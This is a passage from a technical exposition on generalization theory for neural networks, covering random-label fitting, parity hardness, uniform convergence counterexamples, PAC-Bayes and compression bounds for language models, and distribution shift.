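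Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels did no better than chance, as expected. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and some of these runs started converging sooner than those with real images and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images are further apart than natural images of the same class. This fits the theory above, in which inputs that are close together slow training.

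On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without any adjustment of the training settings. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

The last network in the table has 512 hidden units for 50,000 examples. The construction above needs one unit per example, and the convergence theorems need many more, so neither explains this result. The result is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns the hardest samples. Gradient descent is therefore a better finder on these data than the theorems guarantee.

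In this report's terms, the same algorithm searched the same class $H$ twice and found a (nearly) consistent hypothesis both times. The small Inception network had an error of about 14% in one case and about 90% in the other. An error bound that depends only on $H$, the sample size and the hypothesis being consistent must hold in both cases, so it can't be below about 90%.

The random labels alone don't violate the definition of learning. No function can predict them, so $\mathrm{opt}_P(H)$ is also 90% and the network does as well as possible. Uniform convergence fails, however, because the sample error is 0 and the true error is 90%. To get a failure in the realizable setting, suppose the network can also fit 100,000 images with random labels. Let $P$ choose uniformly among these images, each with its label fixed. Some network in $H$ then labels every example correctly. But 50,000 draws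 from $P$ miss about 61% of the images, and any algorithm will mislabel about nine tenths of those, so its error is about 55%.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment with random labels counts against the view that gradient descent only reaches a small, simple part of $H$, and that this part is the relevant class. If the reachable class were simple, training error and true error would have to be close. Random labels force the true error to be high, so the training error would also be high, but it was almost zero. Any explanation of why the networks found in practice predict well must therefore also take the data into account, as the next section discusses.

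The convergence theorems can't explain why the trained network is accurate, since they hold for any labels of bounded size. Zhang and colleagues likewise concluded from their experiment that what makes training easy must differ from what makes the trained network accurate.

### Parity functions and the information in a gradient

Gradient descent can fit random labels on a fixed sample, but it can't learn some simple rules efficiently. The parity function of a set $S$ of binary inputs is 1 if an odd number of the inputs in $S$ are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are $2^n$ such functions on $n$ inputs, one for each $S$.

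A small network can compute any of them. Its hidden units receive the sum $s$ of the inputs in $S$, and the construction for points on a line gives the zigzag

$$[s]_+ - 2[s-1]_+ + 2[s-2]_+ - 2[s-3]_+ + \dots,$$

which is 0 when $s$ is even and 1 when $s$ is odd. This takes at most $n$ hidden units.

Parities are also easy to learn in the realizable setting. Let $c_i$ be 1 if input $i$ is in $S$ and 0 if not. Each example gives a linear equation in the $c_i$, modulo 2. If the example (1, 1, 0) has label 1, for instance, then $c_1 + c_2$ is odd. Gaussian elimination solves these equations in polynomial time, so it is an efficient finder. By the counting bound, about 1,480 examples are enough for 100 inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

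To see what gradient descent can find out about $S$, write the labels as 1 and −1 and assume that all $2^n$ inputs are equally likely. Let $g(x)$ be the rate at which the network's output on $x$ changes with one particular weight. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, the derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It is the correlation between the label and $g$.

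Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero and the $2^n$ parities, treated as vectors, are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the correlations of $g$ with all the parities add up to the average of $g(x)^2$, which is at most 1 if $g$ stays between −1 and 1. The average squared correlation is then at most $2^{-n}$. With 100 inputs, a typical correlation is no larger than $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. Estimating a correlation that small would take around $10^{30}$ random examples, because the sampling error of an average of $b$ examples is about $1/\sqrt b$.

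The same sum limits what a whole training run can reveal. At most a million parities can have a correlation above 0.001 with a given $g$. For all the others, a derivative computed with an error of up to 0.001 can equal the derivative for coin-flip labels. A network with a billion weights that trains for a million steps computes $10^{15}$ derivatives, which together can distinguish at most $10^{21}$ parities from coin flips. There are about $10^{30}$ parities on 100 inputs, so training can follow exactly the same path for all but one in a billion of them.

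This argument depends on a large number of possible targets. If we know that $S$ contains exactly three of the 100 inputs, there are only 161,700 possible targets, and the argument no longer rules out learning.

Michael Kearns's statistical query model generalizes the argument. Instead of seeing examples, a learner in this model asks for the average value of a function of $x$ and $y$ with values between −1 and 1, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. An efficient learner may ask only polynomially many questions, and $1/\tau$ must also be polynomial. Kearns proved, without any unproved assumption such as RP ≠ NP, that no efficient learner of this kind exists for parities. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) treats gradient descent as a statistical query algorithm, since each derivative is an average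 over examples. Gradient descent treated this way can't learn the class of ReLU networks with width proportional to $n$ in polynomially many steps.

### When stochastic gradient descent can match any learner

In practice, gradient descent averages over a finite batch, and the result can retain information about individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what can be learned depends on the batch size $b$ and the precision $\rho$. In the paper's model, each step uses $b$ fresh examples and rounds every derivative to a multiple of $\rho$.

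If $b\rho < 1/8$, then for any learning algorithm that works from random examples, there is a differentiable model on which stochastic gradient descent does almost as well. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, the model can be a neural network of polynomial size. If $b\rho^2$ is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the product of the number of steps and the number of weights, stochastic gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner. With $\rho = 0.001$, the first result covers batches of fewer than 125 examples, and the second covers batches of well over a million. For batch sizes in between, the power of stochastic gradient descent is unknown, except that it can always do at least as much as a statistical query learner.

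The first result works by recovering individual examples from averages. Suppose a batch has four examples and we ask what fraction of them have label 1. The true answer is a multiple of $1/4$, so an answer with an error below $1/8$ determines the exact count. If the count is three, we choose label 1 with probability $3/4$ and label 0 otherwise. We then take a new batch, ask what fraction of its examples have the chosen label and a 1 as their first input, and continue choosing one bit at a time in this way. Once exactly one example in a batch matches the label and bits chosen so far, the answers give its remaining bits. This produces a random example from $P$.

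A gradient step can compute the answer to such a question. Take the model $f(x) = 1 - w\,\varphi(x)$ with $w = 0$. It outputs 1 on every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the loss. After one step of size 1, $w$ equals the average of $\varphi(x)$ over the batch, with examples labeled 1 counted as 0. The rest of the network is a circuit that computes the next question from the stored answers and finally runs the learning algorithm on the recovered examples. For parities, that algorithm would be Gaussian elimination.

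Ordinary gradient descent on a fixed sample of $m$ examples, without fresh batches, can also match any algorithm that uses $m$ examples if the precision $\rho$ is less than $1/(8m)$. For 50,000 examples, 19 bits of precision are enough.

Abbe and colleagues warn against using these results to explain the success of deep learning. The network's initial weights must already encode the learning algorithm, and these very specific weights look nothing like those used in current practice. Each learning algorithm also needs its own network. A single network that could learn every quickly computable function would contradict standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The theorem gives no reason to expect a network with ordinary random weights to learn the parity of a large unknown set.

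### Hard targets without bad local minima

Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, a class of models in which gradient descent fails to learn parities for a reason other than getting trapped in a local minimum, where every small change of the weights increases the loss. In these networks, the inputs enter at the leaves of a tree, and each node combines the vectors it receives from below. A node's output is linear in each of these vectors separately but can contain their products. Such a network can compute any Boolean formula that uses each input once. For example, if the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for 0 and 1, one node can compute AND or XOR ("exactly one is 1"). A tree of XOR nodes computes the parity of all the inputs, so this class also contains targets that gradient descent can't learn efficiently.

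Furman and colleagues prove that, for every target the network can represent, a local minimum of the average squared error has zero error if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights that compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this minimal-norm property if it starts from such weights. Even without the property, there is a path from any weights with nonzero error to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. The proofs of the main theorems have been checked in Lean.

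The theorem covers both easy and hard targets, so the absence of bad local minima can't explain why some targets are easy. Furman and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. They show that every point with zero gradient and positive loss has a node that uses fewer dimensions than it has available, so the network is in effect smaller than it could be.

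For the parity of $n$ inputs, they examine the point at which every entry of every node is $1/2$. The network then gives both answers equal weight on every input. Each of the $n/2$ leaves receives two inputs and ignores them, so the output can't depend on all $n$ inputs until every leaf has changed. The root must also change before it can favour one answer. The possible improvement is therefore a product of at least $n/2 + 1$ small changes, and within a small distance $r$ of this point the loss can fall by at most

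$$C\,r^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$. With 64 inputs and $r = 0.1$, that is $C \times 10^{-33}$. A way down exists, but the surface is so flat that gradient descent could take exponentially long to find it.

This calculation concerns one saddle point, and the paper does not prove that training passes near it. It also does not prove that other hard targets have similar saddle points, though Furman and colleagues conjecture that they do. The theorems use the average loss over all inputs instead of the loss on a sample. Without the theorems' conditions, there can be bad local minima, and some ordinary nonlinear networks are known to have them. The result shows that targets can be hard even when the landscape has no bad local minima, but it does not identify which property of practical targets makes them easy.

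## What the bounds say about trained networks

The random-label experiment showed that a bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the sample size and a perfect fit to the training data can't explain why a trained network predicts well. A bound that also depends on the function training returned might do better. We can see how much better it has to be by putting the sizes of real networks into the finite-class bound.

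### Parameter counts for modern networks

An image classifier with 10 million 32-bit weights can compute at most $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so $\ln|H|$ is about $2.2 \times 10^8$. In the realizable setting, the bound on the error of a consistent hypothesis is roughly $\ln|H|/m$, which is about 4,400 for $m = 50{,}000$ training examples. Error is a probability and never exceeds 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information. Lowering it to 0.1 would require about 2.2 billion examples.

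With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the weighted bound guarantees that a consistent network has error below 0.1 if its description takes at most about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. If the network makes some mistakes on the sample, the bound guarantees a true error within 0.1 of the sample error only if the description takes at most about 180 bytes. Both limits are far below the 40 million bytes that the classifier's weights take up.

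For a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, $\ln|H|$ is about $8.9 \times 10^{10}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the realizable bound requires about $9 \times 10^{11}$ independent examples and the agnostic bound about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$. Text datasets can approach these sizes if we count tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Amber dataset, which has 1.2 trillion tokens. This is a fifteenth of what the agnostic bound requires. It is more than the realizable bound requires, but that bound doesn't apply to text, because the same opening words can continue in many ways and no function always predicts the next token.

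Tokens are also not independent examples. An article that mentions a rare name once will probably mention it again, so 1,000 tokens from one article contain less information about language than 1,000 tokens from different articles. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore treat each document as a single example in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). If the average document had 1,000 tokens, Amber would contain 1.2 billion examples, about 1/15,000 of the number the agnostic bound requires. Cutting the documents into shorter chunks and drawing chunks at random makes the draws independent, but the guarantee then applies to the fixed collection they come from, not to new text.

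### Bounds over the outputs of a training method

Gradient descent will never return most functions in $H$, so we could look for a bound that holds uniformly over only the functions that the training method returns on typical samples from $P$. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct cases in which even such a bound fails, although every function in the smaller class predicts well.

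Their simplest case is a linear classifier with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has two parts. The first is $x_1 = 2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, so it reveals the label. The second part, $x_2$, consists of $D$ random numbers with variance $32/D$ that have nothing to do with the label. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$. One gradient step from zero weights gives

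$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The classifier has learned the useful direction $u$, but it has also stored the noise from all the training examples. The table shows the effect when $m = 1{,}000$ and $D$ is one million. Both contributions are multiplied by the label, so a positive total means a correct prediction.

| Input | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Prediction |
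|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | Wrong about 4 times in 100,000 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | Correct |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | Wrong |

Reversing the noise in every example of the training sample $S$ gives a second sample $S'$, which is exactly as likely as $S$ because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may fail on a set of samples with total probability $\delta$. If $\delta$ is at most $1/4$, then with probability at least one half neither $S$ nor $S'$ belongs to this set. The bound must then hold for the classifier trained on $S$ when we measure its sample error on $S'$. That sample error is 1 and the true error is almost 0, so the bound on their difference can't be much below 1.

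Nagarajan and Kolter's result is consistent with the theorem that a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds for it. The theorem concerns all distributions, and linear classifiers in a million dimensions have a VC dimension of over a million, so 1,000 examples could never be enough for every distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) draws the same distinction.

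Nagarajan and Kolter's second case uses a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to classify 1,000-dimensional inputs by which of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1, they lie on. As the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label. The new sample is again as likely as the original, but the trained network misclassified every point in it. This part of the argument relies on an experiment, whereas the linear case has a proof.

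They also measured how some published bounds that use measures of the weights' size, instead of the number of weights, behave on handwritten digits. In five-layer networks trained on one example at a time, the test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$ but the bounds grew as $m^{0.68}$. With 16 times as much data, the error would be about 3.3 times smaller and the bounds about 6.6 times larger. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

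### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) accepts the examples but applies uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained classifier. In its illustration, the inputs are lists of bits, and the classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of the training inputs. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, its true error is below $10^{-26}$. Yet any uniform bound over such classifiers is close to 1, because a sample made up of those opposites is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets every input in it wrong.

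The stand-in discards the first $k$ bits of every training input and replaces them with random bits for each prediction. Its average true error is the same as the original's, but its error on the opposites is about $2^{-k}$, compared with 1 for the original. With $k = 30$, their theorem limits the original classifier's expected gap between true error and sample error to about 0.00001. The argument combines a uniform bound for the stand-in with a separate proof that the stand-in and the original have equal average error. To apply it to a real network, someone would have to find a suitable stand-in and prove that its average error equals the network's.

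Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the failure on the two spheres to how the network's output scales with its input. In a ReLU network with no thresholds or added constants, lengthening an input by 10% multiplies the output by 1.1. The sign stays the same, so a point and its partner on the other sphere always get the same label. Adding a small constant to the output changes this only slightly. They prove that a larger constant removes the effect in infinitely wide networks, and their experiments support this. They doubt that the example matters for data where an input's direction carries information about its label. Their explanation doesn't affect the linear case.

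A third reply is to use bounds that cover fewer predictors. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) considers only predictors with zero error on the sample at hand. The classifier trained on $S$ gets all of $S'$ wrong, so such a bound doesn't cover it when the sample is $S'$. The paper proves that these bounds explain the success of perfectly fitting predictors in linear regression with Gaussian data, if the predictors' weights are not too large. The realizable bounds derived earlier also cover only consistent hypotheses. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their argument requires a bound on differences in both directions and doesn't rule out success for training with an explicit penalty on large weights.

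### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Most of the bounds that are informative for neural networks apply to a modified version of the trained network. One method is to compress the network, for example by rounding its weights or removing some of them, and then apply the weighted bound to the compressed network. The bound's complexity term depends on the length of the compressed description, regardless of how many functions the architecture could compute.

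PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to random predictors. Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution $\pi$ over networks, called the prior. After training, we choose a second distribution $Q$, called the posterior, and draw a fresh network from $Q$ for every prediction. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{\pi(h)}.$$

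A theorem of David McAllester, in a version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once, the average true error of networks drawn from $Q$ is at most their average sample error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If $Q$ always picks the same network $h$ and the prior is discrete, the divergence is $\ln(1/\pi(h))$. We then get the weighted bound back, with a slightly larger logarithmic term.

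Randomness reduces the number of bits needed to specify the weights because they can be specified imprecisely. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.05. This weight contributes 0.44 nats, or 0.64 bits, to the divergence, compared with 32 bits for an exact value. A weight whose posterior equals its prior adds nothing to the divergence.

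In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method on a network with about 471,000 weights that classified handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They started from a trained network, put a normal distribution around each weight, and adjusted the means and spreads to minimize the bound. With 55,000 examples, the divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per weight. The random network had a sample error of 2.8% and a test error of 3.4%, and a sharper form of the theorem gave an upper bound of 16.1% on its true error. With random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound was vacuous. The method therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which no bound based on $H$ alone can do.

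Bazinet and colleagues report much smaller bounds for PAC-Bayes networks of 2.28% on ten-class handwritten digits and 14.04% on CIFAR10, where the divergence was only 1.62. But they first trained an ordinary network on part of the data (60% or 70% for CIFAR10), built the prior around it, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. A divergence this small means almost all the learning took place before they fixed the prior, so the bound works much like a test on held-out data.

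If we only want a guarantee on a trained network's error, an ordinary test set is hard to improve on. With 10,000 test examples not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the test error, for a network of any size. A bound computed from the training data is useful mainly as an explanation, because it identifies a property of the trained network, such as having a short description, that is sufficient for good predictions.

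### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, in bits, is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a useful bound has to be lower than this.

The weighted bound requires a loss with a limited range, but the loss has no upper limit because the model may give the correct token a probability close to zero. The 2023 paper by Lotfi and colleagues solves this by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform guess. If the guess makes up 10% of the mixture, the range of the loss is about 18.8 bits, and mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token.

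To get a short description, the researchers restricted the training of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. The weights start at random values that a short seed reproduces. Training adjusts only a much shorter list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expands into changes to the full network, so only that list needs to go into the description. Counting documents as examples, the researchers obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token. This corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 50,000 for random guessing. The bound for a normally trained GPT-2 was 70.76 bits per token.

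The restriction made the model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the normal model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues found a way to use the number of tokens as the sample size $m$. Given the text so far, the loss on the next token has an expected value, and the actual loss differs from it by an amount that averages zero. These differences can depend on one another, but Azuma's inequality limits their sum much as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent terms. But the guarantee covers only the contexts in the training text, with a new random token after each one.

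With so many more examples, the descriptions can be longer, and it is enough to round the weights of a normally trained model.

| Model | What counts as an example | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, restricted training | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, normal training | Document | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded weights | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
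| LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit weights | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit weights | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Simple statistics of the text can't explain the GPT-2 result. A table of how often each token follows another has a bound of 10.5 bits, and tables that use longer contexts have worse bounds because they are larger.

The larger LLaMA2 model has the worse bound even though it predicts better. The bound on how often the top prediction is wrong is 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3% for the 70-billion one. The larger model's bound is worse because its description is longer. At 2 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, we estimate that description length adds about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger, so the sample errors must be roughly 41% and 38%.

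Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, look at models whose training data grows with their size, at about 20 tokens per weight. This ratio gives roughly the best model for a given computing budget. With $b$ bits per weight, the cost per token is

$$C \approx \frac{b\ln 2}{20},$$

whatever the size of the model. In the earlier token bound, the range of the loss is multiplied by $\sqrt{C/2}$. Finzi and colleagues use an inequality that takes the variance of the loss into account, as Langford's formula does, so that the leading term is $C$ times the loss of uniform guessing. For $b = 3$, the factor falls from about 0.23 to 0.10.

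In a typical case, the bound exceeds the sample loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The sample loss is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11. As models grow, $C$ stays constant, but the loss varies less from token to token and rounding raises the loss less. The guaranteed gap therefore shrinks with size, which matches what happens in practice.

The latest improvement comes from shorter descriptions of the model. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a model by how it learned instead of by its weights. A student model repeatedly samples candidate training texts from its own predictions, using a random number generator with a known seed. A teacher model, which trains on real data, selects one of the candidates, and the student trains on it. Anyone who knows the seed and the index of each selected candidate can rebuild the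 student exactly, without the teacher.

The description grows only where the two models' probabilities differ. Suppose the student gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. Recording a million such tokens directly would take about a million bits, while recording the teacher's choices takes about 29,000 bits if the student proposes all the tokens in one batch.

Qiu and colleagues describe models trained on the best ratio of data to weights using close to 1 bit per weight. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from 3 bits per weight to 1 would reduce the leading term from about 1.1 nats to 0.4. For billion-parameter models, Qiu and colleagues report better guarantees than rounding would give even if it did no damage, and these guarantees improve with scale.

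Other recent attempts have been less successful or narrower. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's active internal features instead of its weights. Its bound for GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits, barely below the loss of uniform guessing. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) measures complexity from the losses during training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this measure has correlations above 0.9 with the actual gap between training and test performance. But the paper's bound holds only for a finite test set fixed in advance.

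### What a bound on a copy says about the original

All these language model bounds apply either to a student or to an altered model whose weights are rounded or whose predictions are mixed with a uniform guess. Such a bound proves that the architecture can compute a function that has a short description and predicts well, but not that the original network predicts well. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, for example, setting $w_2$ to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but no uniform bound works for the original. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks are similar, and that compression succeeds because it removes the part that stores noise.

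To carry a guarantee over to the original, we need to know how often the two networks disagree. If the original network $f$ mislabels an example, then either the copy $h$ also mislabels it or the two give different labels. Therefore

$$\mathrm{er}_P(f) \leq \mathrm{er}_P(h) + P\{f(x) \neq h(x)\}.$$

The last term doesn't involve the true labels, so we can estimate it from fresh unlabelled inputs. Bazinet and colleagues do this for several kinds of copy. Their compressed copies take up only 30 to 40 bytes in addition to a network pretrained on separate data.

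| Data | Test error of copy | Bound for copy | Test error of original | Bound for original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |

These bounds are far better than those that apply directly to the original network. A bound based on the size of the weights was more than 300 million percent for the digits.

On CIFAR10 the original is much more accurate than its copy but has a much worse bound, which is a weakness of the inequality. Even if the original made no mistakes, it would disagree with the copy exactly where the copy was wrong, so its bound would be twice the copy's error. A guarantee of this kind therefore can't show that the original is better than the copy.

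Closer copies can be too large for an informative bound. Bazinet and colleagues took two language models trained to classify product reviews and rounded their weights to 4 bits. They could guarantee that rounding changed the error by only about 2 percentage points, but the rounded models were still too large for an informative bound on their own error.

### Random networks that fit the data

Compression bounds are tighter for networks with short descriptions. The random-sampling bound of Buzaglo and colleagues depends instead on what fraction of weight settings produce the true labelling rule. It suggests a different explanation for the success of large networks, that most weight settings that fit the data may also predict well.

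Their procedure draws weight settings until one fits, which amounts to choosing uniformly among the consistent settings. With $\delta = 0.01$, the chosen network has error $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most 1%, over both the random sample and the random choice. By Markov's inequality, for at least 90% of samples, at least 90% of the consistent settings have error below $\varepsilon$.

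A network with 784 inputs, 10,000 hidden threshold units and 8-bit weights has about 7.9 million adjustable numbers. If a network with only 10 hidden units could label every example correctly, the large network would compute the same rule whenever 17,851 of its numbers had the right values, by the same calculation as for the 61-weight network. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 2 million examples are then enough, compared with 870 million from the plain count. This is 440 times fewer, but still more than the 50,000 or so examples in the image datasets above.

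The argument assumes that a small network generates all the labels without noise. If some labels are wrong, the small network no longer fits the sample and the bound doesn't apply. The calculation also doesn't show how large a network is needed to generate the labels of real images. The sampling procedure is not an efficient consistent-hypothesis finder. In the example, the guaranteed upper bound on the number of draws is about $2^{142{,}808}$.

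People use gradient descent instead, so the explanation applies only if gradient descent finds networks similar to those chosen at random. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on training sets small enough for random guessing to work. They drew random weights until a network fitted all the examples, and also tried other search methods that don't use gradients. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore doesn't seem necessary for good predictions when the training set is small.

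Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found in 2024, also with small samples, that making networks wider improved the predictions of those trained by stochastic gradient descent, but not of those chosen at random from the networks that fit the data. Making networks deeper worsened the predictions of both groups similarly. The advantage of width therefore seems to come from gradient descent and not from the share of good networks among those that fit the data. Neither experiment can show what happens with 50,000 examples, where random guessing would almost never find a network that fits.

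## Shifted inputs and step-by-step generation

All the bounds so far concern new examples from the distribution that produced the training data. A system in use often receives inputs from other distributions, and a network that generates text takes its own earlier output as part of its input.

### Where the proofs use a common distribution

The finite-class proof multiplies the probabilities that a bad function labels each training example correctly to get $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which requires the examples to be independent. Suppose the camera at the secured entrance takes 20 nearly identical pictures of each visitor. A sample of 1,000 pictures then contains only about 50 independent tests. A function that is wrong for 5% of visitors fits all 1,000 pictures with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. If the pictures were independent, the probability would be $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times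 10^{-23}$.

The factor $1-\varepsilon$ requires training and future examples to come from the same distribution, because the proof uses $\varepsilon$, the function's error on future examples, as the probability of a mistake on a training example. The VC proof swaps examples between the real sample and the imaginary second one, which leaves the probabilities unchanged only if every example is drawn independently from the same distribution $P$. A test set's guarantee likewise covers only the distribution that the test examples came from.

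### The same mistakes under another distribution

Suppose a network at the entrance misclassifies every visitor who wears a mask and classifies everyone else correctly. If 1% of visitors wear masks, its error is 0.01. If half of visitors wear masks during an epidemic, its error rises to 0.5, although neither the network nor the correct labels have changed.

The error grows fiftyfold because masked visitors are now 50 times as common. In general, if the labelling rule stays the same and no set of inputs is more than $w$ times as likely under the new distribution $Q$ as under $P$, then $\mathrm{er}_Q(h) \leq w\,\mathrm{er}_P(h)$. When $w = 50$, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 under $Q$ requires an error below 0.001 under $P$. For the 61-weight network with 8-bit weights, the realizable bound then requires about 343,000 examples instead of 6,860. If $Q$ produces inputs that never occur under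 $P$, there may be no large enough value of $w$.

### A bound for a changed distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that doesn't need such a ratio. For every $h$ in $H$,

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(h) \leq \mathrm{er}_P(h) + D + \lambda.$$

The discrepancy $D$ is the largest difference between $P\{g(x) \neq g'(x)\}$ and $Q\{g(x) \neq g'(x)\}$ over all pairs of functions $g$ and $g'$ in $H$. The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\mathrm{er}_P(g) + \mathrm{er}_Q(g)$ over all $g$ in $H$.

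To prove the bound, let $g$ be the function that attains $\lambda$. The earlier inequality relating a trained network to its compressed copy gives $\mathrm{er}_Q(h) \leq \mathrm{er}_Q(g) + Q\{h \neq g\}$. The term $Q\{h \neq g\}$ exceeds $P\{h \neq g\}$ by at most $D$. When $h$ and $g$ disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so $P\{h \neq g\} \leq \mathrm{er}_P(h) + \mathrm{er}_P(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

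In the mask example, suppose some other function in $H$ labels everyone correctly, so that $\lambda = 0$. If only the proportion of masked visitors has changed, the largest change in any event's probability is 0.49, so $D = 0.49$. The bound is then $0.01 + 0.49 = 0.5$, which equals the new error.

We can estimate $\mathrm{er}_P(h)$ from labelled examples held out of training. Estimating $D$ takes unlabelled inputs from $Q$, so it has to wait until those inputs arrive, and it can take a great many. By the formula in the paper, a million inputs from each distribution leave a margin of error of about 0.07 for the ten-input perceptron and about 0.44 for the 61-weight network, whose VC dimension is up to 414. The computation is also difficult, since it amounts to finding the pair of functions whose disagreements best distinguish inputs drawn from $P$ from those drawn from $Q$, which is a form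 of sample-error minimization. A faster approximate search may miss the best pair and make $D$ look too small.

The joint error $\lambda$ depends on labels from $Q$. Suppose the site stops admitting contractors, who make up 30% of visitors. The distribution of images does not change, so $D = 0$. A network that was perfect under the old rule still has $\mathrm{er}_P(h) = 0$, but now $\mathrm{er}_Q(h) = 0.3$. Every function misclassifies each contractor under one of the two rules, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.3, but we could not detect this from any number of unlabelled images. With enough labelled examples from $Q$, we could measure $\mathrm{er}_Q(h)$ directly and would not need the bound.

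A few labelled examples from $Q$ can still improve training. Ben-David and colleagues minimize $\alpha$ times the sample error from $Q$ plus $1-\alpha$ times the sample error from $P$. The corresponding weighted true error differs from $\mathrm{er}_Q(h)$ by at most $(1-\alpha)(D+\lambda)$. A larger $\alpha$ reduces this difference but makes the result depend more on the small sample from $Q$.

### Running a predictor for T steps

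A language model generates text one token at a time. Its base predictor $f$ takes a string of tokens and returns the next one, which we append to the string before applying $f$ again. Starting from a prompt $x$, the tokens are

$$y_1 = f(x), \quad y_2 = f(x\,y_1), \quad \dots, \quad y_T = f(x\,y_1 \cdots y_{T-1}).$$

The end-to-end function maps $x$ to the final token $y_T$, which we treat as the answer. The full list of tokens is the chain of thought. For example, if $f$ returns the XOR of the last two bits, the prompt 01 produces 1, 0, 1 and 1, so for $T = 4$ the answer is 1.

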